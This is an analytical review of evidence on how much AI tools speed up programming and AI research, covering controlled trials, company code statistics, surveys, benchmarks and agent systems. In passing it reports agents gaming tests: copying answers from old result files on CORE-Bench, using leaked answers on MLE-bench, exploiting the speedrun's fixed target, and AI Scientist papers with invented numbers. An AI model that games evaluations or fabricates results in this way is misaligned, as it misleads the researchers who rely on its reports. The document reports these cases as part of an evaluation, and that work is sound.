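Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the first controlled trial in May and June 2022 and reported it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as possible, for pay that fell from $160 to $20 the longer they took. Of these, 45 chosen at random could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code as a programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took an average of 71 minutes and the others 161. That is 56 percent less time, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent.

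The task suited a language model very well. Writing a toy web server is a standard exercise with many examples online, twelve automatic tests determined whether the code was correct, and nobody had to fit it into a larger system. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied the same tool in people's ordinary jobs. Microsoft offered it to half of 1,746 developers from September 2022. Accenture, a consulting firm, offered it to 61 percent of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order over two months that autumn. The economists counted weekly pull requests, which are bundles of changes submitted for colleagues to review.

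Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent of those who received it signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure passed 40 percent only after two reminder emails. Simply comparing the groups would therefore have understated Copilot's effect on its users. If half of a group accepts an offer and the group's average output rises by 5 percent, the effect on those who accepted is about 10 percent. Cui and colleagues used a version of this correction.

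Copilot raised its users' pull requests by an estimated 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at a manufacturer, but only the Microsoft estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The pooled estimate was 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs hit 42 percent of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was a 39 percent fall, with a standard error almost as large, and including it lowers the pooled gain to 21 percent. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of changes, while at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

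Pull requests are also a weak measure because a developer can split one job into two. Google's internal trial avoided this problem by timing everyone on the same task. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers in June and July 2024 to add a logging service to code they hadn't seen before, starting from ten files and 474 lines. The half with AI features switched on took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the rest. After adjusting for seniority and for how much each engineer normally coded, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21 percent. The interval around that estimate ran from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more, so the adjusted result was no longer statistically significant.

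Based on these trials, code completion plausibly produces a gain of around 20–25% in professional work, well below the gain on the toy web server.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

Unlike these trials, METR's focused on people who knew a large body of code intimately. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were popular open-source programs with strict standards for new contributions, and they averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with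 a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

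The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were fairly good at predicting how long each job would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. An expert who already knows the fix gains little from a suggestion, and the model lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

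The sample of sixteen people was small, but the slowdown persisted across different ways of measuring and estimating it. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result, which they noted was consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. AI research involves both kinds of programming. A short script to test an idea is more like the toy web server, while the software that runs a company's largest training jobs is closer to a mature project with a million lines of code.

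The trial also ended just as agents were improving. In preliminary evaluations, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to these tasks without help, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules.

### Why the repeat trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the time saved, and it considers its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

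A controlled comparison requires people to do some of their work without AI, which many were no longer willing to do. Some developers declined to join the study, and many who did join held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes each but doesn't change the time for the other six. AI then reduces the total from 10 hours to 7, a saving of 30 percent. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the seven tasks left in the trial take 7 hours without AI and 6.25 hours with it, a saving of 11 percent.

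Other problems made the comparison less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which did less to make up for the inconvenience of working without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that the bias from missing tasks is somewhat limited. It estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resembled the latter group, including them would not change the overall estimate much. But the tasks that developers expected AI to shorten most are also the most likely to be missing.

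The developers' reluctance is only indirect evidence. It shows that they expected large gains or disliked working by hand, and participants in the first trial had also believed in a gain that didn't exist. METR still judged from its conversations with developers that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year before. The size of the gain is unknown, but METR's judgment seems right, since the returning developers' result moved by 37 percentage points in AI's favour even with some of the best cases left out.

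Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by using firms' existing records. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used activity logs from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both code assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic's trouble with code review is therefore common, and because of it even an accurate measure of one developer's speed overstates the organisation's gain.

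### Code output at the AI companies

Anthropic's record of merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared codebase, differs greatly from the trial results. The amount merged per person each day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

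Chatbots and code completion had no obvious effect on Anthropic's output. A gain of a quarter, like the one Cui and colleagues estimated, might be hard to spot in such a series, but no larger gain seems to have occurred before agents arrived. Most of the increase came after the end of 2025.

Anthropic attributes the eightfold increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average, the total code divided by the number of people who had contributed any in the previous twelve months. A minority running many agents at once could account for much of the increase. Anthropic also warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its staff differ on quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026.

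Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so counting them as four years of progress would overstate the gain.

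Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged lines as of May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure is conservative because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines and Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result.

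A share of this kind measures where the lines came from. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might now accept 75 suggested lines and type 25. Another could still type 100 lines and get 300 more from an agent. AI's share is 75 percent in both cases, but the first programmer's output hasn't changed, while the second's has quadrupled. Neither the share nor the output includes the time spent on prompts and checking, or shows who decided what the code should do. In September 2026, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26 percent (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), far below Claude's share of the code.

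The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative about output as it approaches 100 percent. A rise from 80 to 90 percent would mean that total output had doubled if people kept typing the same amount, but it could mean no increase at all if they typed less.

### What developers report

Surveys can collect people's own estimates of how much more they get done, which code counts do not measure. In Anthropic's 2025 staff study, 132 employees reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work and being about 50 percent more productive. Later polls produced higher estimates. When Anthropic asked 16 staff members about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, their estimates of the gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. In March, 130 employees from its research teams answered a poll about the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent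 claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller than fourfold but found the overall claim plausible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a much lower figure in a podcast interview in February, estimating that coding models produced a total speed-up of 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. He appears to have meant progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power, so the two figures may be compatible.

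According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on the poll's 16 answers when it argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) objected that the poll was little evidence either way, because of its small size, its framing and its coarse questions.

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a larger survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also included questions about the value of the work, such as how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have had to hire. The median answers put the value of their work with AI at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. METR expected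 speed to increase more than value if people spend part of the time they save on less valuable "Cadillac tasks".

On one of the value measures, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The first figure refers to the same months in which Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown. The two results could both be right, since the people and the work were different, but the contrast is a reason to treat the respondents' estimates with caution.

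METR found other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

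People have misjudged AI's help in both directions, so the error in METR's first trial can't be used to correct every survey. Freelancers in Peng and colleagues' study estimated that Copilot raised productivity by 35 percent on a task where it made its users more than twice as fast. The surveys agree on the direction of change between 2025 and 2026, but they are a poor guide to its size.

### From code output to researcher uplift

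Kwa therefore started from the code itself. His figure of about 2.8 for researcher uplift (*U*) came from the Cobb–Douglas formula, where *M* is the growth in code output (here 8) and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI (he assumed 0.5):

*U* = *M*^*β*

The same calculation for earlier quarters gives about 1.6 for the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and 2.4 for the start of 2026.

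The obvious objection is that Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between coding and everything else a researcher does. The true value might be lower, if code is useless without careful thought about experiments, or higher, if a researcher can make up for less thought by testing more ideas. Kwa replaced the formula with a general one in which the elasticity, *σ*, can vary. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive and researchers divide their time as usefully as possible, then

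*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*. But only one value of *g* fits an eightfold rise in code for each value of *σ*, so Kwa could solve for it:

| Elasticity *σ* | Output per hour of coding (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
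| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code adds little by itself, so researchers cut their coding time from 50 to 17 percent and have about two-thirds more time for other work. Code output can still rise eightfold only if AI makes coding far faster. At an elasticity of 2, extra code adds a lot, so researchers spend 83 percent of their time on it. Code output then rises eightfold with a much smaller gain in code per hour, but other work falls to a third of its old level.

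That the effects cancel so neatly is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, the change in the logarithm of *U* is approximately

*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that, so raising the elasticity by a full unit changes *U* by only about 2 percent. If code output had risen 20-fold, the same approximation would change ln *U* by 0.37, nearly twenty times as much. Kwa's method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's output keeps growing.

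The share of time spent coding affects the uplift much more than the elasticity does. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. In the simple formula, the uplift would fall to 1.9 with a share of 30 percent and rise to 4.3 with a share of 70 percent. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

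The eightfold increase in output may itself be overstated, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. From the data of METR's 2025 trial, Kwa calculated that developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing 8 by his middle estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and an uplift of about 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models did not seem much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 should mostly be real. But researchers who no longer have time to read their code may not notice it growing longer.

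Other code works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of how the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such work still has some value if people use their time sensibly. Someone who spends one hour with an agent on a job that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably expects it to be worth at least one hour of ordinary work, or a twenty-fifth of what the line count would imply. But people don't always do so, and several developers have said they enjoy coding with agents. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code far more than high-stakes code, his estimates fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Correcting for wordiness as well brought them down to around 2.

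Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, thinks the corrections could be even larger. He suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.7 times as much useful code, and the square root of 2.7 is about 1.6. He also questioned whether Anthropic counted the right people, since not everyone who merges code there does research.

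All of these estimates assume that AI helps only with code. That assumption was already too pessimistic by 2026, because agents had begun to run experiments as well as write the code for them. Even a modest 1.3-fold gain on the rest of a researcher's work would raise Kwa's estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

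## Running experiments and carrying out research tasks

Agents now also do some of the work that comes after coding, such as watching runs and reading results, but few studies have measured how well they do it. Chan and colleagues, for instance, found only limited data on how much AI helps with monitoring and fixing training runs. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method, and from a few systems that have taken research from an idea to a result.

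### Repeating published experiments

Even repeating an experiment can be hard. In a 2022 challenge, researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data, and fully succeeded with only 18. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can do this kind of work, using 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model was. It solves a task only if every answer is right. In September 2024, the best agent solved 21 percent of the hardest tasks.

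Scores rose quickly in 2025. *Claude Code*, a results page from Princeton University, lists 42 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 78 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 when run with Anthropic's coding agent. An outside researcher submitted this setup, which did far better with Opus 4.5 than the Princeton team's own. In December 2025, after correcting a few grading errors, the team declared on its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, that the test was solved.

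Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the agents' logs for *Life After Benchmark Saturation* and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which an agent could take a shortcut, such as copying a number from an old results file without running anything. Scores stayed high on a corrected set of 39 tasks, with the best agent solving all of them and the next four solving 38 each. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent of the tasks in one setup and 51 percent in another.

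In repeated runs, the agents solved 93 percent of tasks but reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a researcher can't use it to decide which results to check.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial with 20 papers from machine learning and social science. People working with an agent reproduced results in about half the time it took people working alone. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent were still unfinished at the three-hour limit. The task suits AI well because the code already exists and is unfamiliar to the person.

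CORE-Bench also leaves out much of what makes real experiments difficult. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that the benchmark's papers come from a website whose projects are already known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues also kept only code that ran in under 45 minutes and needed a fairly simple command. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether agents can handle problems such as a training job that fails in its third week on thousands of chips.

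Rebuilding an experiment without the original code is much harder. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and barred them from using the authors' code. Each agent had to write the software itself and leave a script that would reproduce the results on a fresh machine. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers divided the work into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each covering whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match. The score is a weighted average, so an agent gets credit for correct code even if none of its results match.

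In April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main comparison, at 21 percent. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41 percent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 27 percent. The model led early on, writing a lot of code in the first hour, but then barely improved, and people overtook it after about 24 hours.

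Later scores are harder to interpret. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists 63.5 percent for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without specifying which version of the test produced the score. A cheaper version grades only the code, without running it. o1 scored 43 percent on that version and 24 percent on the full test, so a good part of the apparent progress since 2025 could come from using the easier version.

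### Improving on a starting point

Most AI research tries to improve on earlier results rather than reproduce them. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI agents do this on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best prediction model for a dataset. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. It earns a medal if its entry would have earned one against the human competitors, which in a large contest means finishing in the top tenth. In October 2024, the best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34 percent of them.

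Agents failed mostly because they managed their experiments poorly. They overloaded the machine's memory and crashed their own runs. They seldom considered how long their code would take, and they often produced no valid entry even though they could check validity at any time. Giving GPT-4o a second graphics processor made no clear difference, and the researchers found no attempt to use it in the several logs they read from those runs.

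By February 2026, the best entries on the leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* with no known use of leaked answers had won medals in 61 percent of competitions. On the hardest group of competitions, the best such entry won medals in 42 percent. Another entry reached 78 percent overall, but its makers acknowledged that it used leaks. In one competition, for example, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed, and the data can include the giver's username, which reveals that the request succeeded. Agents can also use newer methods than the original competitors had, so a medal in 2026 is a somewhat smaller achievement than it was then.

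RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, is closer to the work of an AI company. Its seven open-ended problems include making a piece of code run faster on a graphics processor. On most of them, agents and people can check their score as they go. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

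Agents could try solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained little from extra time. They mostly used it to start over and keep the best attempt. Experts spent their first hours understanding the problem and then built on what they had learned. PaperBench showed the same pattern, although people took longer to overtake the agents.

Much better agents have appeared since RE-Bench was published, and the benchmark is not well suited to measuring how well they work over long periods. No expert worked on a single attempt for longer than eight hours, so there are no human scores to compare with those of an agent that works for several days.

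### The AI Scientist

People chose the problem in all these tests. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, also tried to automate that choice. Its AI Scientist, released in August 2024, began with a small working experiment that people had supplied. A language model proposed a change, searched for similar papers, edited the code, ran the experiment and wrote a paper. An automatic reviewer then graded the paper. Each paper cost about $15. Siegel and colleagues noted a month later that critics were already questioning the papers' quality.

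Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the system and published their evaluation in early 2025. Coding errors caused 42 percent of its experiments to fail. Its literature search was so poor that it presented a standard training technique, splitting data into very small batches, as new. Some of its papers contained invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to a rushed undergraduate paper, though they were impressed that a machine could produce one so cheaply.

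A second version in 2025 no longer needed people to supply a starting experiment. Sakana arranged with the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, to submit three papers the system had written for ordinary review. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

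The paper that passed peer review did so at a workshop, and workshops accept most submissions, while the main conference rejects most. Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and its staff had picked those three from a larger number that the system wrote. The successful paper reported that a training method did not help much, which suited a workshop about disappointing results. The system completed the whole cycle from idea to write-up, but nobody used its findings to build a better model.

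### AlphaEvolve's small closed loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved the training of later models. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts that may be changed, and supplies a second program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and stores the good ones in a database. The models draw on these for their next proposals, so improvements build up over many rounds.

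One of the programs AlphaEvolve worked on was a kernel, a small piece of code that repeats one kind of calculation many times on a chip. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini models. The tables are too big for the chip's fastest memory, so the software cuts them into tiles, and the best way to cut them depends on their shape. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tiles that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind reported that this kind of tuning had previously taken engineers months and now took days.

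The drop from 23 percent to 1 percent follows from Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that saves 1 percent of total training time, the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 percent.

Gemini models improved the software that trains Gemini models, which is a real but very weak feedback loop. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year, AI companies gain 1 percent every one and a half to three days. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months. To sustain the loop, a Gemini model trained slightly more efficiently would have to find further gains of the same size that its predecessor had missed, and it is hard to see how a 1 percent saving would enable it to do so.

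AlphaEvolve succeeded with the kernel partly because a computer can time a kernel quickly and reliably, and so can test thousands of versions. Testing a new way of training an entire model takes far more computation. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to its data centres, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. That problem too had a clear score and a fast way to simulate the outcome.

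### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a broader task than optimizing a kernel, but it still has a clear score. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants may change almost anything about the training method. People had cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than 90 seconds by March 2026, so an agent that starts from there has to find an improvement that dozens of enthusiasts missed.

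In 2026, METR used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the sum of money at which spending on an agent and spending on a person give the same improvement. Agents tend to give more improvement for smaller sums, and people for larger ones.

To find that point, METR needed to estimate how much it cost for people to make training one percent faster. Two of the most successful contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six of their records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. That is about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were lower than what the two contestants remembered. It settled on 16 hours per percentage point, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

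Six models then worked on the March record. Each could use up to 32 graphics processors at once and spend about $10,000 over five days. METR reran the solutions that the models reported as faster, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will get some fast runs by chance. The reruns showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were due to chance. The other four models made real progress, with expenditure horizons from about $600 to $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 percent faster.

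The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Model | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | If it costs $2,500 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |

All of these sums are small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of time that METR estimates people have put into the contest. Not all of the agents' gains were useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes amounting to about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 had noticed from its own logs that the program was slow at loading data, and rewrote that part in a way the maintainer admired. But most of the work was "fiddling with knobs", adjusting settings such as how long each stage of training lasts. Some changes only exploited the fact that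 the contest ends at a set target. One froze part of the network when the model had almost reached the target, which saves time in the contest but would be little use for training anything else.

Although an agent can do better than a person for the first $1,000, a company can't get the same gain again by running the agent for another $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower at every height but can reach further up.

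In a hypothetical case, an agent can find only three improvements, each worth 1 percent and costing $200. For $600, it delivers what would cost $7,500 in human work. Its expenditure horizon is therefore $7,500, the amount of spending at which human work achieves as much as the agent. A second run adds nothing because the agent has already found every improvement it can. The company should use the agent first and then pay people to find further improvements.

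The account predicts that an agent's advantage should shrink as agents do more work on a problem, because they use up the kinds of improvement they can find. It should not shrink in the same way when people do more work, because people find improvements at all levels of difficulty. The March record already contained some work by AI, which would have left fewer easy improvements for METR's agents. If the account is right, each new model can find some improvements that its predecessors could not, but these then run out. Progress through this channel would depend on how much more each new model can find, and running more copies of an old one would add little.

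METR's figures may be too low. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, because the agents had a large cluster and used it freely. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 in total on computing for all their records. METR expects thriftier agents to reach the same point for less money, but doesn't expect them to get much further. The agents also worked alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

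In earlier trials, METR had started the agents from a 2024 record, and they did suspiciously well. Opus 4.7 had learned about later records from its training data and proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements". Any test based on an old public problem carries the risk that the training data includes later solutions. For the March 2026 record, METR checked the models for knowledge of later records and found no sign of it.

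### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Agents work alone in benchmarks and contests, but at an AI company they work with people who can correct them. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives the most detailed figures on such work. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

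At eight hours per workday, 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, or an average of one agent per person running day and night. This figure measures time, not results. An agent might do a week's work in an hour or spend a night repeating the same mistake, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Use is also uneven. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. For comparison, eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

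In August, the number of experiments per person running them reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. The count also depends on the size of the experiments. New safety restrictions that month moved some work from OpenAI's newest class of models to others, which may have made it easier to run many small experiments.

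Other changes are easier to attribute to agents. Researchers used them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs in August than in January, though very little for high-level planning. Over the same period, researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal technical support channel. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. This shift saves time for both the researcher with the problem and the specialist who would have fixed it.

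OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It is unclear how much human time this took, because a one-line correction and an hour spent fixing the agent's work both count as an intervention. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the system could not determine. These are likely to include a disproportionate share of research with no clear right answer, so the rates probably overstate how well the agents perform.

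Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because an intern is supervised, the definition allows for frequent human intervention. It also allows for people to choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, as they still do at OpenAI.

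The claim is therefore more modest than it may sound, but it still describes a large change from 2024, when agents often failed to submit a valid Kaggle entry. It is weakest for longer tasks, because the intervention figure that OpenAI highlighted covers jobs of up to one working day, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for jobs of several days.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that none of the family's three models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model meets that threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, a standard an intern would not meet. OpenAI's next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments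 with less human supervision.

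## Computing power and the time experiments take

An agent may write an experiment in ten minutes, but the job then has to wait for free chips, and the researcher has to wait for the result. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give it 900 times the labour. Most named the running time of experiments as the company's main limit, and one said there was already a backlog of jobs. Their guesses for how much faster AI would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

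Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. But even their highest guess is a tiny fraction of 900.

### Writing, queuing and running

AI has clearly shortened the time it takes to write an experiment, which is one part of the wait for results. This helps small experiments most, because coding takes up most of their time. If a test takes eight hours to write and one hour to run, and AI cuts the writing to one hour, the result arrives after two hours instead of nine, or 4.5 times as fast. A larger experiment might take two days to write, one day in the queue and five days to run. Cutting the writing to a quarter of a day shortens the total from 8 days to 6.25, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

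OpenAI's figures on its own research don't include how long experiments wait for chips, and AI could lengthen or shorten that wait. AI agents lengthen it when they submit more jobs, but shorten it when they watch jobs overnight and restart the ones that crash, because a crashed job can hold on to chips without using them. Agents also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

The training run has changed least. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a large training run can take three months or more. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent. A company can also avoid some long runs by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long runs slow progress.

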